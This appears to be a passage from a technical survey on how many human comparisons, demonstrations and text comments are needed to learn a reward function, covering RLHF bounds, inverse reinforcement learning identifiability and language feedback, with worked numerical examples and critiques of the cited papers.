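Here ŵ stands for the learned weights, w for the true ones, d for the number of features and n for the number of comparisons. B is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The double bars measure the typical error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the questions that people answered. The measure also includes a small penalty, of size λ, for errors in directions that no question tested, and this adds the term λB² on the right. Finally,

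γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB))

where L is an upper limit on the length of an option's feature vector, so that no reward can be larger than LB.

Apart from γ and λ, this is the same one-over-root-n law. The new element is γ, which equals p(1 − p) for a pair with a reward gap of LB and shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ², which is 26 when LB is 1, about 22,600 when LB is 5, and 485 million when LB is 10.

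Part of the factor is real, because large gaps are harder to measure. At a gap of 5, fewer than one answer in a hundred goes against the better option, and measuring the gap to within 0.1 takes about 15,000 answers. But the bound treats every question as if its gap were the largest possible. It also contains γ squared, while the standard-error formula contains p(1 − p) only once, because the proof combines the flattest possible likelihood with the largest possible noise. In the ten-feature example, the number of comparisons needed depends on the average of 0.207.

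Simulations by Drago and colleagues show that the reward range also matters in practice. Their method first has to identify which questions are close to ties. In small environments with nine state-action combinations, raising the largest reward from 1 to 5 increased the rounds of questions needed for this step from 4,300 to about 191,000 at the strictest setting. The second figure is an average over five environments that differed enormously.

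Learning a good policy doesn't require measuring large reward gaps. Ten unanimous answers are enough to discard a bad response, whether its reward is lower by 5 or by 10. After that, the useful comparisons are between the current policy's responses and slightly better ones, where the gaps are small and p(1 − p) is close to 0.25. It may therefore be possible to learn a good policy without the number of comparisons growing exponentially with the reward range. Chen and colleagues (2025) pursue that goal in *Avoiding exp(r) scaling in RLHF through preference-based exploration*.

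Bounds like these are more reliable for how a number grows than for the number itself. Drago and colleagues also give a formula for a number of noisy answers that is always sufficient. For 20 combinations, one step, a permitted error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about ten billion answers, even if every question is a perfect tie. The standard-error formula gives less than a million for the same questions. That is still a lot, because estimating 20 separate rewards to within 0.1 each is much harder than estimating ten weights to within an angle of 16°.

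Zhu and colleagues also prove that a policy that simply picks the action with the highest learned reward will in some cases lose at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the project collects. As in the earlier example with 100 actions, the policy picks an overrated action, here one that rarely appears in the questions. Their remedy, pessimism, considers all the weights that the answers leave plausible and chooses the policy whose worst result across those weights is best. The loss then falls as one over the square root of n, provided the questions cover the good actions well enough.

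A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, but these aren't six independent answers. OpenAI split rankings into pairs to train InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from human rankings. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that maximizing the likelihood of the whole ranking gives a more precise estimate from the same data.

### Which pairs people compare

In the ten-feature example, every feature varied equally between the two options, but in real data some features vary less than others. If one feature differs only a tenth as much as the others, learning its weight equally well takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The bound by Zhu and colleagues doesn't reflect this problem, because it measures the error on the questions people answered and not on those that will matter later.

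*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the problem with a quantity called connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, across all pairs of reward functions the model could learn, of their average squared disagreement on the training comparisons to their disagreement on the responses that will matter later. If people compare only short paths with short ones and long paths with long ones, two reward functions can agree on every comparison and still disagree about whether long paths are better, so connectivity is zero. For a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the amount of variation in the direction in which the comparisons vary least.

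The other quantity in their analysis is the margin, the reward gap between two options. Their bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs in the right order, has the form

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (constant × complexity)/(k² × connectivity)

for whichever k gives the best result. The complexity term shrinks as comparisons accumulate and is larger for more flexible models. The reasoning is that a pair stays in the right order unless the error in its gap exceeds its margin. Pairs with margins below k count as lost, and the second term limits how many of the others can be wrong.

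Large margins help here because they make it easier to get the order right. Near-ties were the best questions earlier because the goal there was to measure the size of the gaps.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this with a program that answered comparisons between 16 responses according to their known rewards. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, improved accuracy, especially with few comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

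The root-n law can be a poor guide to how many comparisons a neural network needs. In one experiment, the rewards lay between −1 and 1, and a program answered the comparisons exactly according to the Bradley-Terry model. The typical error of the learned rewards fell from 0.242 after 128 comparisons to 0.098 after 131,072. That is about a 2.5-fold reduction, but under the law it should have been 32-fold. The error did not fall at all between 128 and 512 comparisons. The law applies only when there is enough data to determine every weight, and this small network had more than 4,000 weights.

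They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset for language models. They tested all four models on the same response pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Another reward model, rather than people, supplied the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
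| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy differs by eight percentage points between datasets with the same number of comparisons. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so they contain few of the distinctions in a general test. Accuracy rises with connectivity only loosely, though. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because its training data came from the same source as the test.

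### Picking the best of several responses

Projects that train language models often widen the margins with best-of-N. A model writes N responses to a prompt, somebody picks the best one, and the project pairs it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that increasing N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the best responses take up a growing share of the comparisons.

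The formulas are simplest when the rejected response is an independent draw from the model. If very many responses are possible, the gap between the learned rewards of two responses approaches (N − 1) × log(F₁/F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of the model's responses that each one beats. The gap between a response that beats 90% of the others and one that beats 50% is 0.59 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16. The learned reward keeps the person's order, but the sizes of its gaps don't measure strength of preference, because they depend on N and on the model that wrote the responses.

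In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, where a reward model again picked the best responses, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. On synthetic data, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values from 8,192 pairs upwards, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10% ahead of N = 8. This reversal didn't occur with the UltraFeedback prompts.

The paper recommends a large N when human answers are scarce. Whether this saves any human time depends on how people find the best response. The paper estimates that this takes at most log₂N comparisons, or four for 16 responses, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons in total. 2,048 choices among 16 responses would then require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 they are supposed to replace. A large N saves time only if people can pick the best response almost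 at a glance, which the authors consider plausible for images. If people do make all 15 comparisons, it would be wasteful to keep only one pair.

Choosing the right candidates can also reduce the number of answers needed. The gap in learned reward between two responses grows with the share of candidates that lie between them in quality. A project therefore needs many mediocre candidates to distinguish harmful responses from acceptable ones. In the experiment on safety data, adding low-scoring candidates raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

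### When few features matter

A language model may describe each response with thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to what the person wants. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that the number of comparisons needed then depends mainly on how many features matter. If only k of the d weights differ from zero, the best achievable squared error with n comparisons is proportional to (k/n) × log(d/k) instead of d/n. If 100 of 2,048 features matter, k × log(d/k) is about 300, so reaching the same error takes about one-seventh as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

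The learning method doesn't need to know which features matter, but trying every possible set is impractical, since there are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100. Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The penalty's coefficient should shrink as one over the square root of n. This method comes close to the best possible rate if the relevant features don't overlap too much with the others in the data. Without that condition, the proven bound on the squared error falls only as one over the square root of n.

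They tested the penalty on a dataset of human comparisons called rm-static, using a language model with 2,048 features in its last layer. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% when they trained only the weights on these features, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. Both gains are relative to training with no penalty, so some of the improvement may come from having any penalty, whether or not it sets weights to zero. The share of features with nonzero weights also rose from about 4.5% with 800 comparisons to 7.5% with 3,200. This is natural when the penalty shrinks, but it means the experiment doesn't show how many features matter to people.

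### Practice without more questions

Wang and colleagues prove that more practice need not mean more questions. Their proof uses a program that handles the learning algorithm's requests for rewards and keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit people's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new run, the program checks whether these functions nearly agree on it. If they do, the program returns that value without asking anyone. If they don't, people compare the run many times with one fixed reference run. The program then converts the share of answers that favor the new run into a reward gap and removes the functions that no longer fit.

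Each round of questions is about a run whose reward the earlier answers left uncertain, and the number of such runs is limited. Wang and colleagues measure this limit by the "eluder dimension", which is roughly the number of features when the reward is a weighted sum of them. Once the answers have determined the reward, the algorithm can practise indefinitely without asking another question. The person sees only runs that the robot has performed, so nobody has to construct any.

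Up to logarithmic factors, the number of answers grows as D²/(α²g²), where D is the eluder dimension, g is the reward error the learning algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the choice formula over the range of possible gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, α has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' γ, so the exponential factor appears here too. With D equal to 10, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 260,000 before any constants. This is far more than the ten-feature example needed, partly because the method must estimate the reward of every run to within 0.1, rather than just put most pairs in the right order.

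## Estimate how many demonstrations are needed

The number of demonstrations needed depends more on how the learned reward will be used than on how accurate it has to be, which is the main factor for comparisons. A robot may do a task about as well as a person after watching her do it a few times, but a million more demonstrations may not be enough to determine her reward function.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

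Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's total reward then depends only on how much of each feature it collects on average, so a policy that collects the same amounts as the demonstrator earns the same total, whatever the weights are. Their method tries to match the demonstrator's amounts.

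1. Add up each feature over each demonstration, discounting later moments by γ, and average these totals over all the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy to start with and compute its average totals in the same way.
3. Among weight vectors of length at most 1, find the one under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If the margin is no larger than the permitted loss, stop. Otherwise train the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 3.
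5. Mix the policies so that the average totals come as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The robot draws one policy at random at the start of each run.

Suppose the person demonstrates the low path for the cup, with a speed of 0.4, a height of 0.1 and a distance of 0.9. The arm starts with the short path, whose features are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The widest margin comes from weights that point from the arm's features towards hers, in the direction (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6). The low path has the highest reward under these weights, so the arm switches to it and matches her exactly after one round. But these weights penalise speed, which she likes. The method doesn't correct this mistake, because the arm already behaves as she does.

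### From the bound to a number

A limited number of demonstrations gives only an estimate of the demonstrator's averages. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's expected total reward is at most ε below the demonstrator's if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). This makes ε(1 − γ) the permitted loss as a share of the largest possible total.

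The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average. If we rescale the totals to lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of one feature is off by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2τ²m). The chance that at least one of the k features is off by that much is at most k times this bound. Errors in several features can add up, so the proof sets τ to ε(1 − γ)/(2√k). Solving for m then gives the formula.

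For a permitted loss of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Task | Features | Demonstrations in the bound | Demonstrations in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the cup | 3 | 2,900 | none |
| Driving simulator | 15 | 19,000 | one two-minute drive per style |
| Grid of 128 × 128 cells | 64 | 100,000 | a few |

The grid experiment used a simulated demonstrator that followed the best policy. Each of the 64 blocks of cells had its own feature, and about one block in ten carried a reward. Feature matching came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied its actions. It needed even fewer when the program was told in advance which blocks carried rewards.

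In the driving experiment, one author drove in five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies resembled the styles, though sometimes only loosely. In the car-hitting style, the human driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%. There was no true reward to check the policies against, and the authors picked each policy by looking through the results of 30 rounds of training.

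The bound is much larger than these numbers because Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for the most erratic demonstrator possible, such as a driver who spends half of her drives entirely in the right lane and never enters it in the others. Most drivers are more regular. If the share of time in the right lane has a standard deviation of 0.05 between drives, one drive gives the average with a typical error of 0.05, and four drives halve that error. A project can therefore estimate how many demonstrations it needs by recording a few and measuring how much each feature varies between them. Reducing the standard error to s takes about (σ/s)² demonstrations, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature that varies most.

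### Doing better than the demonstrator

The factor k in the bound is unnecessary. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the loss can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives a bound of 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most a third of ε. This reduces the number of demonstrations from 100,000 to 14,000 for 64 features, but raises it from 2,900 to 8,600 for the cup's three features, because dividing the permitted loss by three multiplies the number by nine. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis also applies to the older method, so they don't claim that their own method needs fewer demonstrations.

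They do improve the robot's final behaviour. A robot that matches the demonstrator's features performs close to her level, even if that level is poor. Syed and Schapire instead set up a game in which the robot chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that are worst for that policy relative to the demonstrator. This requires knowing whether each feature is good or bad. Suppose speed and distance from the person are good, height is bad, and some path is faster, lower and farther from the person than the demonstrator's. That path is better than hers under any weights with those signs, so the game favours it over copying her exactly.

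The method also works without demonstrations, by looking for the policy that does best under the worst possible weights. The number of training rounds grows with log k instead of k × log k, which saves computing time but no human time.

### Many correct answers

Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because a mathematics question can have millions of correct answers that differ only in wording. Developers usually train a model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, which teaches it to imitate the writer's style as well as to answer correctly. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the true reward is one of N known candidates, and proves that the usual training can then fail even if every demonstration is correct.

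Their own method needs on the order of (log N)/ε demonstrations, where N is the number of candidates, to come within ε of a demonstrator who always gives a best answer. This rises to (log N)/ε² if the demonstrator is far from optimal. With 1,000 candidates, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, that is about 70 or 690 demonstrations, ignoring constant factors. The number of correct answers makes no difference. If the candidates are all the settings of a neural network, though, log N can be as large as 32 for each weight, so a network with a million weights could need up to 320 million demonstrations at the same ε.

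Picking any candidate reward that fits the demonstrations isn't enough, because a reward that marks every answer as correct always fits and doesn't help in choosing an answer. The method of Joshi and colleagues instead keeps a weight on every candidate and adjusts it based on how the program's answer and the demonstrated one score under that candidate. This lets the program learn to answer well without settling on one reward.

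### Two routes and many rewards

Suppose a robot can bring the cup past the window or past the door, and the person always demonstrates the window route. A reward of 1 for the window and 0 for the door explains her choice, but so does a reward of ½ for each, since both routes are then equally good. The straight-line distance between (1, 0) and (½, ½) is 0.71, so any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of them, however many times she demonstrates the route. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) uses a similar pair of rewards to prove that the error in the estimated reward need not shrink with more demonstrations.

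The difference has no effect until something changes. If a box blocks part of the window route and going around it lowers the reward by 0.2, a person with the rewards (1, 0) would still prefer the window, but a person with (½, ½) would prefer the door.

A person reveals more if she doesn't always take the same route. If she is noisily optimal and takes the window route 73% of the time, the gap between the rewards is 1. With only two routes, a demonstration is equivalent to a comparison, so by the standard-error formula, measuring this gap to within 0.1 takes about 510 demonstrations.

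With more routes, the number of demonstrations proven to be enough becomes enormous. Zhu and colleagues bound the error for the model of Ziebart and colleagues, in which people choose among whole trajectories. The bound falls as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, but it is proportional to the number of possible trajectories. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a given error therefore grows with the square of the number of trajectories, so for the arm with a trillion possible paths it contains a factor of 10²⁴. Zhu and colleagues suggest that treating each demonstration as a set of pairwise comparisons might improve the bound.

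As with comparisons, the actual precision depends on the variety of the options. The sharpness of the likelihood in any direction is the number of demonstrations times the variance, in that direction, of the features of the paths she takes. More demonstrations don't help in a direction where the variance is zero, as happens in the cup example. Adding 11, −1 and 9 to the three weights raises the reward of each of the three paths by exactly 12.4, so the weights (1, −1, 3) and (12, −2, 12) predict the same choices. If these are the only paths available, no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two sets of weights, even if she chooses each path with exactly the probability the formula gives.

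### The set of compatible rewards

If demonstrations can't single out one reward, a learning method can instead describe all the rewards that fit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised this set for a policy that is already known. When the policy and the environment are unknown, both have to be estimated from samples. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning the set to within ε can take a number of samples on the order of

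H³ × S × A × (S + log(1/δ))/ε²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. For nine states, four actions, ten steps, a permitted error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 43 million.

Very few of these samples have to come from a person. The analysis assumes a simulator that takes any state and action and returns both the next state and a sample of what the expert would do. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state at the same step, 90 answers describe her whole policy in this example (nine states times ten steps). The rest of the 43 million samples are for learning how the environment responds to actions. A team that already knows this, perhaps because it wrote the simulator, doesn't need them. But it still needs the expert to say what she would do in states that her own runs might never reach.

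Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues had already studied learning with a simulator, which lets a method jump to any state, in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). They analysed how errors in the estimated policy and environment carry over when the reward is used in a different environment. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi removed the simulator in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method has to reach each state by acting, but in the worst case it needs about as many samples as methods with a simulator.

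Estimating the set perfectly doesn't make it smaller, and it still contains the reward that is zero everywhere. These bounds are therefore useful for understanding what remains uncertain, but they don't give the number of demonstrations needed to identify the person's reward.

### Changing the environment

Changing the task and asking for another demonstration can shrink the set. Suppose the window route is better than the door route by some amount between 0 and 1, and the project can add a known penalty to the window route. With a penalty of 0.5, a person who never errs will still take the window only if the gap is at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the remaining range if the penalty is set at its midpoint. Ten demonstrations narrow the gap to a range of about 0.001, while any number of demonstrations without the penalty would show only that the gap isn't negative.

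Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) analyse this idea in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person has a fixed, unknown reward, and each task adds a known reward to it. If the robot can design the tasks, the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. If someone else sets the tasks, the robot needs a demonstration only when it has done more than ε worse than the person would have. Amin, Jiang and Singh prove that this happens at most on the order of d² × log(d/ε) times, where d is the number of unknown weights in the person's reward.

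Changing how the environment works can also help. For the earlier arm that spills the cup one time in ten, noisy demonstrations can at best reveal the average reward of 8, measured against some alternative of known value. That gives one equation with two unknowns:

0.9 × delivery + 0.1 × spill = 8

A second arm that spills half the time has an average reward of 0, so 0.5 × delivery + 0.5 × spill = 0. The only solution to both equations is delivery = 10 and spill = −10.

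The second environment has to be different enough from the first. If the second arm spilled 12% of the time, exact averages would still determine both rewards, but an error of 0.1 in each average could shift the estimated reward for a spill by as much as 8.9. With the arm that spills half the time, the same errors could shift it by at most 0.35.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if a noisily optimal person acts on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, her exact choice probabilities determine the reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors can also be enough. The second environment helps because a shaped reward that fits her behaviour in one environment would also have to fit it in the other.

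*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a project can run before collecting any demonstrations. The test checks the rank of a matrix built from the environments' transition probabilities. This rank condition is necessary and sufficient for small environments with a finite number of states. The demonstrations may come from several experts if they all share one reward, which is easier to assume of taxi drivers avoiding traffic than of people deciding how close hot coffee may come to them.

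In the cup example, demonstrations at a new table can also tell the two sets of weights apart. Suppose the new table allows a fourth path with a speed of 0.5, a height of 0.1 and a distance of 0.5. A person with the weights (1, −1, 3) would take this path about once for every three times she took the low one. A person with the weights (12, −2, 12) would take it about once for every 37 times. A few dozen demonstrations at the new table could therefore separate the two sets of weights, which no number of demonstrations at the old table could do.

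### Several responses to one question

A program that writes text can offer several drafts, and the user can keep the best one. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, ask how much this reduces the number of demonstrations needed. The program trains on questions that each come with one demonstrated answer. It knows a list of N candidate reward functions, with values between 0 and 1, but gets no information about which is the true one. After training, it returns k answers to each new question and is scored by the reward of the best one. The goal is an average score at most ε below that of the demonstrator's single answer.

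With one answer, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is on the order of (log N + log(1/δ))/ε². With two or more, it falls to the order of

(log N/log k + log(1/δ))/ε

for any demonstrator, however poor. The table shows what this means for 1,000 candidate rewards and 95% confidence. The column for one answer leaves out an unknown constant, while the other two include the constants in the theorem.

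| Permitted loss | One answer | Two answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 | 400 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 99,000 | 4,000 | 1,900 |

Most of the gain comes from allowing a second answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of which is correct, and the demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. If a program must choose one answer by majority vote, it needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be right 95% of the time. A program that may return both answers needs no demonstrations, because one of the two is always correct. But it never learns which one, so allowing two answers doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed to learn the reward itself.

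When the candidate rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, the program starts by giving every candidate the same weight. For each question, it first picks the answer with the largest total weight among the candidates that mark it right. It then repeats this, counting only candidates that mark none of the answers picked so far as right, until it has k answers. After seeing the demonstration, it multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 + k/4 if the candidate marks the demonstrator's answer right but none of the program's, and by ¾ if it marks at least one of the program's answers right but not the demonstrator's. No weight falls to zero, so one bad demonstration can't rule out the true reward.

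The result holds only if the true reward is on the list of candidates, and the method may take too much computation when there are many candidates or possible answers. The theorem also assumes that someone or something picks the best of the k answers perfectly every time the program is used. If a person does this, the project has moved human work from training to use. A robot also can't offer several attempts to choose from if the first one has effects it can't undo, such as spilling coffee.

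Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter goal, in which the program must match the demonstrator under every reward on the list at once. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains, but the extra gain from a larger k can disappear when the permitted loss is small compared with 1/k.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

All these estimates assume that the demonstrator's habits stay the same, but someone using a new robot arm may discover better paths as she goes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two models of such a person to study what can be inferred by watching her, without seeing the rewards she experiences.

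In the less demanding model, we know only that her average loss per step shrinks towards zero as she practises. The robot can then do nearly as well by copying the last action she took in the same state. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than the upper bound on hers. But it isn't guaranteed to learn her reward, because she might take the window route from the first day, which brings back the problem of the two routes.

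The other model assumes that she always chooses noisily, with probabilities that depend on her current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The robot can then recover the rewards, up to a constant, by counting how often she takes each path, taking logarithms and dividing by β. If her accumulated error after t choices grows no faster than √t, the robot's average error also falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The bound is weaker when she rarely takes some path, because the robot has little evidence about it. The robot must also know β.

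Her early choices distort the estimate for a while. In the cup example, the true gap between the low path and the wide one is 0.4. Suppose she doesn't know about the low path for her first 20 runs and splits them equally between the other two paths. She then discovers it and chooses according to the formula from then on. The expected counts give a gap of only 0.09 after 100 runs and 0.37 after 1,000. Discarding the first 20 runs would remove the distortion immediately, but the robot would have to know when she had stopped learning.

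## Estimate what text feedback adds

When a person picks the wide path over the short one, the robot doesn't learn why. She could explain in a few words that the short path brings the coffee too close to her. Text therefore seems to carry more information than a comparison, but the learning method has to turn the words into evidence about the reward, and teaching it what the words mean takes work.

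### From a comment to a preference

Jeon and colleagues' formula for comments needs to know which trajectories fit each comment. Yang, Jun and colleagues learn this link from data in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. Their method handles comments such as "move farther from the stove", which ask for a change in one aspect of a trajectory that the person has just watched. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a pretrained language model turns each comment into a list ψ of the same length. The training data consist of pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. Training mainly minimises

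−log(1 / (1 + exp(−ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))))

which makes ψ point from A towards B. The sentence doesn't have to express what anybody wants. "Move faster" is a correct label whenever B is faster, even if everyone prefers a slow robot.

After training, φ + ψ is the position of an imaginary trajectory that includes the requested change. The learned numbers have no names, but suppose they are the cup's speed, height and distance from the person. The person watches the short path at (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) and says "farther from me", which adds 0.5 to the distance. The imaginary trajectory is then at (0.9, 0.2, 0.8).

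The method first infers that she prefers the imaginary trajectory to the one she watched. This explicit preference shows only that w₃ is positive. Because she could have said "lower", "slower" or something else instead, the method also infers that she values the change she asked for more than the changes she didn't mention. If all steps have the same length, these implicit preferences mean that the weight on distance has the largest absolute value of the three.

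Both kinds of preference go into the Bradley-Terry model. With the true weights (1, −1, 3), the model gives an 82% chance that she prefers the imaginary trajectory to the short path, and a 73% chance that she prefers it to the trajectory that "lower" would have produced. In simulations, using both kinds of preference worked better than using either alone.

The implicit preferences can mislead, though. Suppose the arm's path matches the low path except that the cup travels at a height of 0.9. She will say "lower", because the distance is already fine. The method then infers that a step down is worth more to her than a step away, although under her weights it is worth a third as much. The simulated people in the paper's experiments choose comments this way, picking an aspect according to its weight multiplied by how far it is from its value in the best trajectory. The learned reward is a neural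 network, so it could learn that extra distance stops helping at some point, but this one comment is equally consistent with the wrong weights.

### Three bits instead of one

One of the simulated tasks has five features: the arm's height, its speed, its distance from a bottle, its distance from a cube, and how well it lifts the cube. Each comment specifies a feature and a direction, so there are ten possible comments, and each carries at most log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. A comparison carries at most one bit, so 20 comments could carry as much information as 66 comparisons. The paper's real robot task has three features, so there are six possible comments, each carrying at most 2.6 bits.

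Real comments carry less information, partly because hardly anyone will ask the arm to lift the cube less well. That leaves nine comments, or 3.2 bits each. In this task, the trained system matched the direction of a sentence to the difference between two trajectories in 84.9% of test cases. If it reversed 15% of comments and made no other mistakes, each comment would carry 2.7 bits. Reversing the same share of comparisons would reduce the information in each from 1 bit to 0.39.

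The choice of words adds nothing to this count. Picking out one of the 629 sentences in the researchers' collection for this task takes 9.3 bits, but all the ways of saying "move higher" provide the same evidence about the reward. Repetition adds little, because if she has said "farther from me" about five similar paths, the robot can predict what she will say about the sixth.

### Simulations and a study with ten people

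Yang and colleagues tested comments against comparisons in two simulated environments, using three simulated people in each and three runs per person. The reward learned from comments predicted the simulated person's choices more accurately with fewer queries and led to the best available trajectory sooner. The simulated people took their comments from the same collection of sentences the researchers used to train the system, so these experiments don't test unfamiliar wording.

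The researchers then asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries by typing a comment on a single trajectory and another 20 by choosing between two trajectories. Half of them did the comparisons first. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory with the highest learned reward.

In surveys afterwards, people scored comments 23.9% higher than comparisons on average. Answering a query with a comment took 11.3% less time than answering with a comparison, including typing. Nine people found comments time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for comments). People also rated the robot's behaviour significantly higher over the 20 queries when they gave comments, although these ratings dipped between the fifth and tenth queries.

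The 23.9% comes from questions such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it, so it doesn't measure the error in the learned reward. A comment requires watching only one trajectory instead of two, but the time saving is small. A person could give 22 or 23 comments in the time that 20 comparisons take. If comments taught the robot faster, it must be mostly because each comment revealed more than a comparison did. The instructions told everyone to avoid the pan and left only the speed to personal taste, so the study doesn't show how well comments distinguish people who want different things.

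### The cost of teaching the words

Before anyone gave feedback, the researchers had collected 321 trajectories of the real arm and 496 sentences to train the shared space. One simulated environment used 448 trajectories and 629 sentences, and the other used 324 trajectories and 660 sentences. The researchers produced the sentences by writing short lists of comments and having GPT-3.5, a language model, expand them. They could match sentences to pairs of trajectories by measuring features such as speed instead of describing each pair by hand, but someone had to decide in advance which features people might mention.

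The ten people gave 200 comments in total, fewer than the 320 trajectories collected beforehand. Those trajectories work out to 32 per person for ten users and about 0.3 per person for a thousand. Collecting them could be worthwhile for a company that sells the same arm to many households, but probably not for a team that wants to set up one arm at one table. The system also can't handle comments about objects missing from its training data, so "keep away from the laptop" would require more data if no laptop appeared there.

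### Comparisons with reasons

A person can also add a reason to a comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that should handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one is always red, so a reward function that favors red cubes predicts every answer. More comparisons of the same kind can't correct this mistake, but the reason "the cube is larger" can.

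Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space that represents trajectories. It splits each trajectory's representation into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it, and splits the reward the same way. Training pushes the first part of the reward to explain the preference by itself. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second part of the reward to be equal for both trajectories, so that colour can't explain the choice.

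The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still preferred the larger cube. The table shows the stricter version after training on two tasks together.

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, without reasons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Picking, with reasons | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Placing, without reasons | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
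| Placing, with reasons | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

For picking, 200 comparisons with reasons worked better than 2,000 without. For placing, it took 500 comparisons with reasons to do better than 2,000 without. These results are averages of only three runs, and reasons didn't always help. After training on four tasks, accuracy on pulling a cube was lower with reasons (86.0%) than without them (90.7%).

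Every reason in this experiment was the same sentence, so we can't conclude that a reason is worth ten comparisons. After the first one, the others added no information about what the person wanted. Accuracy on picking was 78.3% when a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons came with reasons and 76.7% when half did. A project where the reason is always the same might do nearly as well by asking the person for it once.

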